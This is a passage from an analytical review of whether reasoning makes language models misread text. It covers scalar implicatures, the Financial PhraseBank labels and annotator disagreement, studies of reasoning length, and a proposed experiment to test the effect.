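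Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to contradict the main result, since it chose "not all" more often with reasoning on. Much of that increase comes from a growing preference for "yes", which was the "not all" answer in the original question. When Kou and colleagues removed the speaker's sentence, and with it the word "some", reasoning still raised Claude's rate of "yes" answers by 7.9 points. When they reworded the question so that "no" became the pragmatic answer, reasoning lowered its rate of pragmatic readings by 13.0 points.

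The researchers also used a three-way format that didn't use the words "yes" or "no". The model had to decide whether the second sentence must be true given the first, may be true or false, or must be false. Reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more literal in this format, by 9.7 points across the logical words. Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed here, but it moved slightly towards the pragmatic reading under both wordings of the yes-or-no question.

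GPT-5 passed the same checks. Its preference for "yes" also grew with reasoning effort, by 26.9 points when the speaker's sentence was missing. That bias should have pushed it towards "not all", but it still moved towards the literal reading, in the three-way format as well. The results for Qwen3-8B are less consistent. With the reworded question, reasoning raised its rate of pragmatic readings by 22.7 points from almost zero, so some of the fall in the main table may come from how the question was phrased. In the three-way format, its reading of "some" still became more literal, by 34.0 points.

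The three-way format also has a weakness. The model judges whether one sentence must be true if another is, which is closer to a question about logic than about what a speaker believes. A literal answer is strictly correct in this format, and the closed models gave pragmatic answers at most 9% of the time. A fall in this format is therefore good evidence that a change isn't just a preference for "yes", but weaker evidence about how a model would interpret a remark in conversation.

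The DeepSeek-V4 exception is harder to assess. Both versions became more likely to read "some" as "not all" when reasoning was on, but the researchers tested them only with the yes-or-no question. The increase could be real, or it could largely reflect a tendency to answer "yes", as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Which inferences become stronger

Reasoning generally helps models with inferences that depend on context. Circa is a set of questions with indirect answers. In one example, someone is thinking of changing jobs, a friend asks, "Do you want a new challenge?", and the answer is "I've been so bored at work." The model has to decide whether the answer means yes, no or neither. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Circa by 17.5 points (confidence interval 12.4 to 22.7), and none of the 14 models Kou and colleagues tested on it became significantly worse with reasoning. The indirect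 answers in the table are weaker evidence because that set has only 95 items, and the gains for Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 are small enough that chance could explain them.

Qwen3-8B also improved by 10.7 points on figurative language and by 22.2 points on presuppositions. Scales of ordinary adjectives gave mixed results. Calling a meal "adequate" suggests that it wasn't good, the same kind of implicature as reading "some" as "not all". Reasoning made Qwen3-8B slightly more likely to draw these inferences from adjectives and Qwen3-4B less likely. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate by 41.7 points, though again only with the yes-or-no question. The shift towards literal readings therefore occurs mostly with "some" and "or", which have exact logical definitions that a model can check a sentence against.

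These results rule out the broad claim that reasoning makes models extrapolate. In most of the models tested, reasoning removed an inference that ordinary readers draw from "some" or "or" without noticing. The results don't rule out a narrower claim, that reasoning makes models draw more inferences from context and knowledge of the world, which is the kind of inference o3-mini made. The question about the stock price gave the model a context, as Alan's question does for Barb's reply, and the model used background knowledge about companies to infer an answer from the sentence. If reasoning makes models better at working out what "I've been so bored at work" implies about a new job, it could also make them more likely to find an implication in "acquires" when there is none. Tests of indirect answers mostly reward a model for finding a hidden meaning. Circa includes "neither" as an option, but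 the published gains combine all the answers, so they don't show whether models also got better at recognising when an answer doesn't settle the question.

One preliminary experiment suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on what the reasoning focuses on at the start. Kou and colleagues began the trace with a fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, then let the model continue as usual. Qwen3.5-9B read "some" as "not all" in 44.9% of cases with this opening and in 1.3% when it reasoned without one. An opening of the same length about careful step-by-step reasoning produced 11.5%, and one about strict entailment produced 5.1%. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, where the opening about intent produced 12.8% and the one about entailment 9.0%. If the effect holds for other kinds of inference, a prompt that asks a financial expert whether a headline will move the stock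 price could lead a model to look for consequences that it would not look for if asked what the headline reports.

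## When a label counts as wrong

The second claim in the diagnosis is that o3-mini's label for the property company was wrong. This claim needs its own evidence because an answer can add an assumption and still have the right label, as the example of the smaller quarterly loss showed. The obvious evidence is that o3-mini's label, "positive", differs from the one in the Financial PhraseBank. The strength of that evidence depends on what the PhraseBank labels record.

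### What the annotators judged

To build the PhraseBank, Malo, Takala and colleagues (*Good Debt or Bad Debt*, 2013) collected sentences from English-language news about companies listed in Helsinki. They recruited 16 annotators, of whom three were researchers and 13 were master's students at Aalto University's business school. Each annotator labelled about 1,500 sentences in a month, which gave each sentence five to eight labels.

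The annotators had to take an investor's point of view and judge whether the news might have a positive, negative or neutral influence on the share price. A sentence that was positive for reasons unrelated to money counted as neutral. They had to use only the information stated in the sentence and avoid conclusions that required speculation or prior knowledge about the company. They had no fixed rules for particular words, but they saw sample labels and did a practice round first.

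A PhraseBank label records how several people with financial training expected investors to react, not how the share price moved. Actual prices would be a poor check on the labels, since a share can fall on good news if investors had hoped for better or if the whole market fell that day.

These instructions count against o3-mini's answer, because its explanations relied on a purchase that the sentence doesn't report, and the annotators had to avoid that kind of speculation. Malo and colleagues also note that news stories tend to describe acquisitions positively, although it is uncertain whether acquisitions add or destroy value. They write that human analysts are generally sceptical of such news and want a lot of background before they call it good or bad. So even an annotator who misread "acquires" as news of a purchase might have chosen "neutral".

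### Where the annotators disagreed

To measure agreement, Malo and colleagues had all 16 annotators label the same 150 sentences and compared their answers in pairs. Two annotators gave the same label 74.9% of the time. The rate depended heavily on which labels they were choosing between:

| Choice between | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Positive and negative | 98.7% |
| Negative and neutral | 94.2% |
| Positive and neutral | 75.2% |

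The annotators almost never confused good news with bad, but about a quarter of the time they disagreed on whether a sentence was positive or neutral. Malo and colleagues attribute this partly to "company glitter", the flattering language companies use about themselves. In one of their examples, a partnership will give a shipping company the chance to renew its fleet and become more efficient. An annotator could take that as a real improvement or as publicity.

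o3-mini's most common error was to call neutral sentences positive, so human disagreement might excuse some of it. A rough comparison suggests that it can't excuse all of it. The confusion matrices in *Reasoning or Overthinking* show how often each model matched the majority label when both the label and the answer were either positive or neutral. Under the direct prompt, GPT-4o matched it 79% of the time and o3-mini 68%. Two annotators matched each other 75% of the time, and that is a lenient benchmark, because a single annotator should agree with a majority more often than with another single annotator. o3-mini fell short even of that, although the human figure comes from only 150 sentences.

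o3-mini's mismatches were also one-sided. About 95% of them were neutral sentences that it called positive, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. People can have consistent leanings too. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical analysis of human labelling, disagreement reflected stable tendencies of individual annotators more than random noise. o3-mini may resemble an annotator with an unusually low bar for good news, whom the others would regularly outvote.

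### The models had different instructions

The annotators could label a sentence "neutral", but the models' only equivalent was "UNKNOWN", which the prompts reserved for uncertainty. That doesn't fit a plain description, because a reader can be certain that it won't move a share price. "UNKNOWN" suits a sentence with both good and bad news well, but the experiment counted that answer as "neutral" too.

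The printed answers include both uses. GPT-4.1 found no new development in the property sentence, then concluded with short reasoning that it couldn't tell whether the news was good or bad. In another example, GPT-4o found good and bad news in an airline's traffic figures and called the result uncertain. Both answers count as "neutral" in the scores.

This wording may have penalised models for becoming more confident. If reasoning makes a model lean slightly towards "YES" or "NO" on a plain sentence, the model is no longer uncertain, and the prompt requires one of those two answers. This could partly explain why GPT-4.1 chose "neutral" less often after short reasoning. But a growing tendency to over-read would also reduce neutral answers, and GPT-4o's share of them barely changed.

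Models also differ in how readily they choose such an option. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions and could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most of them, the most common mismatch with human annotators was choosing this option when an annotator had taken a side. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) offered "undetermined" in a logic test, but most models hardly ever chose it. A fairer version of the financial experiment would offer "neutral" and "can't tell" as separate answers.

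The models also never received the rule against speculation. The expert role in their prompt encouraged them to use background knowledge, and they saw no sample labels. *Does Explicit Reasoning Help in Finance?* suggests that such omissions matter. In that study, carefully written instructions improved results consistently, while reasoning did not. Reasoning substantially lowered accuracy in identifying named entities such as companies, mainly because the models departed from the annotators' conventions.

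### Two labels that a careful reader might reject

The airline sentence reports that traffic rose by 3.2% in January and capacity by 12.2%. The airline measures traffic in revenue passenger kilometres (one paying passenger carried one kilometre) and capacity in available seat kilometres (one seat flown one kilometre, full or empty). Dividing traffic by capacity gives the share of seats filled, so the new share relative to the old one is:

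1.032 ÷ 1.122 ≈ 0.92

The share fell by about 8%. If passengers had filled 75% of the seats a year earlier, they now filled 69%.

Every annotator labelled this sentence positive. Of the twelve answers from the three OpenAI models, only GPT-4o's direct answer agreed. GPT-4o switched to negative with short reasoning and to neutral with long reasoning. GPT-4.1 answered negative under all four prompts, including the direct one, so a model could disagree with the annotators even without writing out its reasoning.

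By the PhraseBank standard, these eleven answers are errors, but neither they nor the label is clearly wrong. The figures in the sentence do imply emptier planes, and an empty seat costs an airline nearly as much to fly as a full one. The label is also defensible, because traffic did grow, and an airline that adds routes may expect to take some time to fill them.

The second sentence reports that a company's net sales rose by 1% to €29 million. The models' explanations add that businesses acquired in the previous financial period contributed €5.1 million of this. The annotators labelled the sentence positive, but the figures allow a less cheerful calculation:

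- Sales a year earlier: 29 ÷ 1.01 ≈ €28.7 million
- Latest sales without the acquired businesses: 29 − 5.1 = €23.9 million
- Change: 23.9 ÷ 28.7 ≈ 0.83, a fall of about 17%

This calculation assumes that the acquired businesses contributed nothing to the earlier year's sales. The company bought them during the previous period, so some of their sales may already be in the €28.7 million. If they contributed €2 million, the rest of the company's sales fell by about 10.5%, and if they contributed €4.8 million, the rest did not fall.

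GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave the positive label when they answered directly. GPT-4o changed to neutral with long reasoning, and GPT-4.1 changed to negative with short reasoning, both because the growth seemed to come from acquisitions and not from the existing business. Vamvourellis and Mehta call this kind of conclusion "economically sound". None of the printed explanations includes the subtraction, which would have made the models' argument stronger. The paper's table repeats the airline explanations for two of o3-mini's answers here, so those two are unusable.

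A third sentence gives both sales figures, a rise from €93.2 million to €93.6 million, or about 0.4%. The annotators labelled it positive, and GPT-4o labelled it neutral under every prompt. They differed only on how large a rise must be to count as good news. Malo and colleagues suggest that separate labels for moderately positive and negative sentences might have led to more agreement.

### Which added premises are legitimate

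The "negative" answers about the airline and the "positive" answers about the property company both add a premise that the text doesn't state, and both conflict with the label. They differ in whether a reader can derive that premise from the text and general knowledge or would need a fact about the particular case that nobody has given.

| Sentence | Added premise | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
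| Airline | The planes flew emptier | The two percentages in the sentence |
| Net sales | The existing business may have shrunk | The sales figures and a general idea of how acquisitions affect them |
| Net sales | The existing business shrank by 17% | Also the acquired businesses' sales in the earlier year, which nobody gave |
| Property company | The company is expanding | Its recent purchases and sales, which nobody gave |

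A cautious conclusion can be justified where a firm one isn't, as the two net-sales rows show. The sales figures favour one side, because the existing business shrank unless the acquired businesses had already contributed about €4.8 million the year before. But adding "may" to o3-mini's answer would not have justified choosing "positive", because a company that "may be expanding" may just as well be shrinking.

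This criterion, applied strictly, would rule out nearly every positive or negative label, including the annotators' own, because a single sentence rarely shows what investors already expected. It makes more sense to read the question as asking about the usual effect of such news, and to apply the criterion to the premise that decides the label. In o3-mini's explanations, that premise is the expansion. Without it, the explanations give almost no support for "positive".

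### The label as the standard, and as one quick reading

Human readings are the right target for predicting how investors will react to a headline. If every annotator took the airline's figures as good news, many investors probably would too, and a model that answers "negative" will predict their reaction badly even if its arithmetic is right. A fluent model can argue for almost any answer, so a fixed label also makes its errors harder to excuse. Malo and colleagues had one annotator review 300 sentences that their own, much simpler program had misclassified. The annotator judged the label wrong in only 1.3% of cases and called another 2.7% borderline, though an annotator may be inclined to trust the group's labels.

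On the other hand, each annotator labelled about 1,500 sentences, and the labels don't include reasons. *SenseAI* (2026), which introduces a competing dataset, criticises existing financial datasets for recording the sentiment but not the expert reasoning behind it. Annotators can also read a sentence differently and still all choose the same label. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), a study of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, found that annotators who chose the same label often gave different kinds of reasons. The people who labelled the airline sentence may have considered the extra capacity and dismissed it, or they may never have compared the two figures.

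The choice of standard can reverse a result. Ozeki and colleagues tested models on 200 short arguments, each with one label for whether it is valid in formal logic and another for whether it is acceptable in everyday reasoning. One argument begins with the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. This is valid in classical logic, where any "if" statement with a false first part is true, but most people would reject it. Reasoning models accepted nearly every argument of this type, so they scored close to 0% by the everyday standard and would have scored close to 100% by the logical one. The researchers assigned the everyday labels themselves rather than taking them from a survey of ordinary readers.

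For the property company, both positions lead to "neutral", the label that the annotators chose and that a careful reader would choose from the text alone, so the second claim holds for that example. It is harder to say how many of the other mismatches were real errors. The airline and net-sales examples justify few of o3-mini's mismatches, because they are positive sentences that models rated lower. Under the direct prompt, o3-mini made that kind of change in only 1.4% of all sentences, but it called neutral sentences positive in 25.3%. Some of those neutral sentences may also contain good news that a careful reader could work out, but the published results don't show how many.

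### Predicting how people will disagree

Researchers can also avoid choosing a single right label by asking models to predict how annotators will divide. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition, scored models on how well they predicted the spread of labels for each item and the choices of individual annotators. If five of eight people called a sentence neutral and three called it positive, this scoring would penalize a confident "positive" less than if all eight had called it neutral.

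Reasoning models have had mixed results at predicting how annotators will disagree, in tests that did not include financial news. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary models built on the same base models. The models estimated what share of annotators would give a text a label such as "hateful" or "expresses a positive emotion". On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. Longer reasoning did not significantly improve their estimates on these items.

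Reasoning itself may not be the problem, because step-by-step prompting helped the ordinary models in 70% of comparisons on the same items. Ni and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards reasoning models for finding a single correct answer. They examined 40 items, mostly ones on which a reasoning model and an ordinary model gave different predictions, and in 85% of cases the reasoning model assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way. However, when the prompt included no examples, reasoning models were on average closer to the human split on four of the five datasets than ordinary models answering directly.

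Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found more benefit from reasoning. They used items with 100 human labels each and measured the probabilities that seven open reasoning models gave to each answer before and after reasoning. The probabilities moved closer to the split among the human labels in 19 of 21 comparisons. This may overstate the benefit, since these models were trained to reason before they answer. When the researchers gave one model another model's reasoning trace, the trace almost entirely determined the accuracy of the top answers, but how closely the probabilities matched the human split depended mostly on the model.

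A better-argued answer isn't necessarily closer to how people read a text. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B make ten predictions of how annotators would rate each item. Averaging the ten predictions improved results on all four datasets, but choosing the prediction whose reasoning another model graded highest did not reliably help. On the sarcasm dataset, averaging reduced the distance from the human ratings from 1.00 to 0.91, while choosing the prediction with the best-graded reasoning gave a distance of 1.01.

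## Whether longer reasoning causes the error

The third claim in the diagnosis is that longer reasoning caused the wrong label. Vamvourellis and Mehta base it mainly on a comparison in which long outputs matched the annotators' labels much less often than short ones. That pattern would also appear if difficult sentences made the models write more, so it alone can't show that length does harm. Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the question and the model the same and change only the reasoning.

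The claim also treats two possible effects as one. A model's labels might get worse as soon as it reasons, or only once its reasoning gets long. A user could avoid the first problem by turning off reasoning and the second by limiting its length.

### Scores by output length

For each model and prompt, Vamvourellis and Mehta sorted the answers by the number of tokens the model generated and split them into five equal groups. The table gives the macro-F1 in each group for two of the prompts.

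| Model and prompt | Shortest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Longest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, long reasoning | 0.812 | 0.799 | 0.737 | 0.678 | 0.619 |
| GPT-4.1, long reasoning | 0.820 | 0.775 | 0.708 | 0.592 | 0.490 |
| o3-mini, long reasoning | 0.850 | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.540 | 0.446 |
| GPT-4o, label first | 0.704 | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.749 | 0.754 |
| GPT-4.1, label first | 0.773 | 0.721 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.697 |
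| o3-mini, label first | 0.858 | 0.801 | 0.723 | 0.627 | 0.499 |

With long reasoning, all three models did worse as their outputs got longer. GPT-4.1 fell from 0.820 on the shortest fifth of outputs to 0.490 on the longest fifth, and o3-mini fell further.

Each fifth contains different sentences, though, and a model may write more about a sentence because it is difficult. Given the direct prompt on the five sample sentences, o3-mini matched the annotators on the smaller quarterly loss after 81 tokens and on the 0.4% rise in sales after 465. It disagreed with them on the property company and the 1% rise in sales after 529 tokens each, and on the airline after 721. The wrong answers were the longest, but the airline sentence requires comparing two growth rates, while the loss sentence contains a single fact.

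An invented example shows how large a gap can arise in this way. A model labels 90% of easy sentences and 50% of hard ones correctly, however long it reasons. It writes short traces for 80 of 100 easy sentences and 20 of 100 hard ones, and long traces for the rest.

- Short traces: (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 82% correct
- Long traces: (20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 58% correct

The gap is 24 points, but making the model reason less would not improve its accuracy at all.

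Macro-F1 can exaggerate such a gap. If one of the fifths contains few negative sentences, a handful of mistakes on them lowers its whole score. The published scores don't show how the labels are spread across the fifths.

Studies of mathematics problems, whose answers are not in dispute, also connect the length of reasoning with difficulty. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) examined versions of Qwen3-8B that researchers had adapted to reason more efficiently. Wrong answers tended to have longer traces than right ones on all three test sets. On a set graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, traces grew longer as problems got harder.

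The relation between reasoning length and accuracy varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. Accuracy fell gradually by about 27 points for QwQ-32B, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved 84.4% of the problems in the group with the longest traces, a few points below its best. The researchers interpret an unusually long trace from DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the model is struggling.

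Difficulty may not explain all of the variation in length. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) used path-finding problems of precisely controlled complexity and found that trace length was a poor guide to that complexity. The researchers suggest that length may largely reflect what the model recalls from its training data. An unusual sentence could then produce a long trace even if a person would find it easy to read. The trace's length would still depend on the sentence, so it would not show that the extra reasoning did any harm.

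### Asking for more reasoning

*Reasoning or Overthinking* contains a better test of reasoning length than the table above. Its prompts for short and long reasoning differ in one word. Each model answered both prompts for the same sentences, so the sentences' difficulty can't explain a gap in scores. The long prompt produced more tokens on average for every model, so if longer reasoning did harm, scores should have been lower with that prompt.

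The long prompt mostly scored slightly higher. The paper groups the sentences in two ways, into four levels of annotator agreement and four levels of reading difficulty, which gives 24 comparisons across three models. The long prompt scored higher in 20 of these, with an average advantage of about 0.01 across all 24. The comparisons overlap because both groupings use the same sentences, and differences this small could be due to chance. The largest exception was GPT-4o on the sentences annotators disagreed on most, where the long prompt lowered its score from 0.548 to 0.505. Overall, the results don't suggest that asking for more reasoning produces more errors.

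The instruction didn't lengthen every answer. On the property sentence, GPT-4.1 wrote 86 tokens with the short prompt and 82 with the long one, so its neutral answer to the long prompt is weak evidence about the effect of long reasoning. o3-mini used 719 tokens with the short prompt and 557 with the long one. Across all four prompts, its output ranged from 529 to 719 tokens, and differences within that range didn't change its positive label. A little reasoning might have led to a different label, but o3-mini never answered after so little.

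GPT-4o's change from neutral to positive fits the claim best. But the paper shows only one answer for each prompt, and language models usually pick their tokens partly at random. If the researchers had run each prompt ten times, GPT-4o might have given both labels under both prompts.

### Giving the label first

Label-first prompting provides a check on the comparison of scores by output length. When an ordinary model writes the label before explaining it, the explanation can't affect the label, so any relation between output length and score must have another source, such as the difficulty of the sentence. This check doesn't work for o3-mini because its hidden reasoning comes before the label even with this prompt.

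When GPT-4.1 gave its label first, its score fell from 0.773 in the shortest fifth of outputs to 0.697 in the longest. Longer outputs can therefore accompany worse labels without causing them, since the label was already written. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.704 to 0.754, which contradicts Vamvourellis and Mehta's statement that performance declines steadily with length across all models and prompts.

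The fall for GPT-4.1 is much smaller than its fall of 0.330 with long reasoning, so reasoning may have caused part of the larger fall. But the label-first prompt limited explanations to one or two sentences, so their length could vary less with difficulty.

Label-first prompting also scored lower than direct labelling. The table gives the macro-F1 on the sentences that the annotators labelled unanimously.

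| Model | Direct | Label first | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.799 |

With the first two prompts, neither model wrote any reasoning before the label. Even so, GPT-4o lost as much from the label-first prompt as from long reasoning, and GPT-4.1 lost about two thirds as much. The form of the prompt can therefore change the labels even when no reasoning comes before them.

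The label definitions may be part of the explanation. The direct prompt defines "YES" as good for the company's stock price in the short term, while the other three define it as "good news". A sentence can contain good news that is unlikely to move the stock price, so the looser definition could turn some neutral labels positive. Every prompt included the question about the stock price, and the reasoning prompts repeated it, which may have reduced the effect of the looser definition. Still, GPT-4.1's loss of 0.091 between direct labelling and long reasoning does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the definition changed too.

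### Many answers to one question

Another way to control for difficulty is to have a model answer the same question repeatedly and compare its longer and shorter traces. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports this comparison for ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. Shorter traces were more often correct, and the relation was stronger for harder questions.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the relation depends on how well the model can handle the question. The researchers compared the length of each trace with the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same question:

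z = (L − μ) ÷ σ

Here L is the length of the trace, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers. On easy questions, accuracy was high at almost every length and dropped only slightly for unusually long traces. On the hardest questions, it was low at every length. Length mattered most on questions the model could solve some of the time, where accuracy was highest when z was at or just below zero and fell when traces were much shorter or longer.

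If sentiment labelling works the same way, longer reasoning should barely reduce a model's accuracy on a plain sentence that is easy for it. GPT-4o was the only model whose label for the property sentence changed with the prompt, so its label would be the most likely to depend on the length of the reasoning.

Comparing answers to the same question doesn't fully solve the problem, because a trace can still be long because the attempt went wrong early. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) therefore compared only traces that followed the same plan. They sampled many answers to mathematics problems from 25 models and paired each shorter trace with one at least 1.5 times as long. Another language model checked that the two plans matched.

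Before this pairing, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252 for one small Qwen3 model. With the plan held fixed, the relation almost disappeared. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, longer traces were 0.5 percentage points less accurate (confidence interval 0.0 to 1.0). For five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, longer traces were 1.9 points more accurate.

These results are good evidence that extra words alone do little harm, at least in mathematics, but they don't rule out the harm that Vamvourellis and Mehta describe. A trace that adds an expansion to the property sentence makes a different argument from one that doesn't, so a comparison limited to matching plans would exclude that pair. Wang and Reid also found that the content of the extra tokens mattered. Restating a step made no difference to accuracy, but checking one tended to go with correct answers.

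*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* gives more direct evidence that the content of reasoning can reduce accuracy. When the researchers removed failed attempts from the traces, accuracy improved substantially. An added assumption could mislead a model in a similar way, but the experiment removed attempts that the model had already abandoned, whereas o3-mini never abandons the expansion in its explanations of the property sentence.

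### The same model with reasoning on and off

The best tests of whether reasoning does harm at all compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Huang and Wang include such tests, but they also compare different models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model that DeepSeek built R1 from. The table lists the two kinds of comparison separately.

| Test set | Different models: mean change | Different models: higher with reasoning | Same model: mean change | Same model: higher with reasoning |
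|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, 2 labels | −5.9 | 0 of 10 | +0.5 | 9 of 14 |
| Amazon reviews, 5 labels | −7.6 | 2 of 10 | +0.5 | 6 of 14 |
| GoEmotions, 27 labels | −2.2 | 5 of 10 | +4.3 | 12 of 14 |

The mean changes are in F1 points and come from prompts without examples. The counts include each pair twice, once without examples and once using each model's best score with any number of examples. Huang and Wang say all 42 same-model comparisons were made without examples, but that is true of only half. In that half, reasoning raised the score for five of the seven models on IMDB, three on Amazon and six on GoEmotions.

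On IMDB film reviews, the reasoning model did not beat the ordinary one in any of the ten comparisons between different models. But when the same model was tested with and without reasoning, reasoning helped more often than it hurt. Most of the apparent damage therefore seems to come from other differences between the models.

The study's two most striking numbers come from different kinds of comparison. The 19.9-point loss on IMDB compares two models, DeepSeek-R1 (78.0) and DeepSeek-V3 (97.9). With examples in the prompt, both scored 99.3, so R1 could judge the reviews. The 16-point gain on emotions compares one model, Magistral, with its reasoning on and off.

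The Amazon reviews are the closest match to the financial sentences because only they have a neutral label. Without examples, reasoning changed scores on these reviews by anywhere from -10.2 points for a small Granite model to +12.2 points for Magistral. These overall scores don't show what happened to the neutral reviews. Product reviews also usually give an opinion, unlike descriptions of a company's business.

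Huang and Wang also found that on clearly positive film reviews, reasoning models often brought up a minor fault, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally chose the wrong label. If the review mentions the subplot, the model has given too much weight to something in the text, whereas o3-mini gave weight to a purchase that the text doesn't report.

Overall scores can hide a large change in one kind of answer. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B whether each of 800 letter strings was a palindrome. With four examples in the prompt, turning reasoning on lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%. The published figures imply that the model got about 55 strings wrong only with reasoning on and about 2 wrong only with it off. In nearly all the new errors, the model rejected a real palindrome.

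Without examples, reasoning improved the same model's accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. Gemma4-31B's accuracy barely changed on the easier tasks, including palindromes. Reasoning can therefore create a one-sided error on a simple task, but the effect may depend on the model and the prompt. Larni and colleagues caution that switching reasoning on or off also changes the hidden formatting around the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trace. The same caution applies to Kou and colleagues' tests of "some", which kept each model's weights fixed.

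*TextReasoningBench* tested amounts of reasoning between these two extremes by comparing seven methods of text classification, from answering directly to exploring several branches of reasoning. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning typically gained 1–3% on large models. The methods that search through branches often did no better than direct answers, and many of the methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens. The researchers conclude that moderate reasoning helps and excessive reasoning leads to overthinking, especially in small models. But searching through branches differs from writing a single trace, so length may not explain the worse results.

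### Imposed and natural length

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, varied the length of reasoning more directly, using tasks designed to make long reasoning fail. In one setup, they set the length with token budgets and instructions ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", or with effort levels for OpenAI's models. In the other, they set no length, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by the length of their reasoning.

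Both setups compare answers to the same questions. The imposed setup gives better evidence of cause because the researchers chose the budget before the model could make an error. However, the budget was a loose control on reasoning length, since larger budgets produced only modestly longer traces.

One task is trivial counting, where the answer is always 2. A prompt might consist of a statement that the user has an apple and an orange, one to five irrelevant statements about probability, and a question about how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without reasoning, but in both setups its accuracy dropped to 85–90% as it reasoned longer.

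DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped much further, from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest when there were five distractors. This happened only when R1 chose its own length, so its longest traces may mostly have been a sign that it was already struggling with the question. But the imposed budgets may also not have produced the same kind of traces. The result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence that reasoning can cause a model to miss a question it would otherwise get right. o3-mini's accuracy showed no clear change with length in either setup.

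These distractors are in the prompt, whereas o3-mini supplied the expansion itself. A second task is closer to that error. The model had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Without example students, it had to rely on general assumptions about what affects grades. Hours of study correlated most strongly with the real grades (0.73). As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which were worse predictors. A link between sleep and grades, like the idea that a company acquiring offices is growing, is plausible in general but may not hold in a particular case.

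Longer reasoning also made o3-mini's grade predictions worse in both setups, although the paper calls the decline under imposed budgets "consistent" in one place and "partial" in another. With imposed budgets, however, Qwen3-32B improved, and Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no clear trend. When the models chose their own length, only o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 clearly got worse. The o3-mini results are the most direct evidence that longer reasoning can harm the model from *Reasoning or Overthinking*, but predicting a number from a list of facts is a different task from judging what a sentence reports.

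The framing of a question can matter as much as the length of the reasoning. Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models often noted the resemblance and tried the puzzle's complicated solution. With imposed reasoning budgets, o3 became more accurate when the researchers added distractors, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

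The word "headline" in the financial prompts could have misled the models in a similar way. The prompt would then have caused the misreading, though a longer trace would give a model more room to develop it.

On standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant facts added to the problems, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that most of their own tasks are artificial. The failures show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it harms the labelling of ordinary sentences.

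### An experiment that could settle the question

Nobody seems to have published a test that varies reasoning length on plain sentences and records the assumptions the model adds. The PhraseBank could supply the material, since it has about 1,390 sentences that every annotator called neutral. Researchers could select 300 that only describe a company and write a second version of each that reports an event. For example, a second version might say that Pacific Office Properties Trust has just bought an office building in Phoenix. The second versions would show whether a model simply calls everything neutral.

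An open model with a reasoning switch, such as Qwen3, would suit the experiment. Every condition would use the same question and label definitions, with "neutral" and "can't tell" as separate options, and each item would be described as a sentence, not a headline.

The model would label every sentence many times with no reasoning and many times after 50, 200 and 800 tokens. At each limit, the software would stop the trace and ask for the label. If p(L) is the share of plain descriptions that the model labels positive after L tokens, the effect of reasoning is:

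Δ(L) = p(L) − p(0)

Stopping a trace partway is unnatural, so some runs should let the model finish. Others should replace the trace with meaningless filler of the same length. In some of their tests, Wang and Reid found that filler brought none of the benefit of more detailed reasoning. If filler made the labels more positive too, the content of the reasoning could not be the only cause.

People who hadn't seen the final labels would also mark where each trace first adds an unstated assumption. The researchers could then stop the trace just before and just after that point. If the label changed from neutral to positive between the two stops, that would be strong evidence that the assumption caused the error.

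Because every condition uses the same sentences, the researchers could count how many labels change in each direction. Suppose reasoning changed the labels of 30 of the 300 descriptions from neutral to positive and 12 from positive to neutral. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

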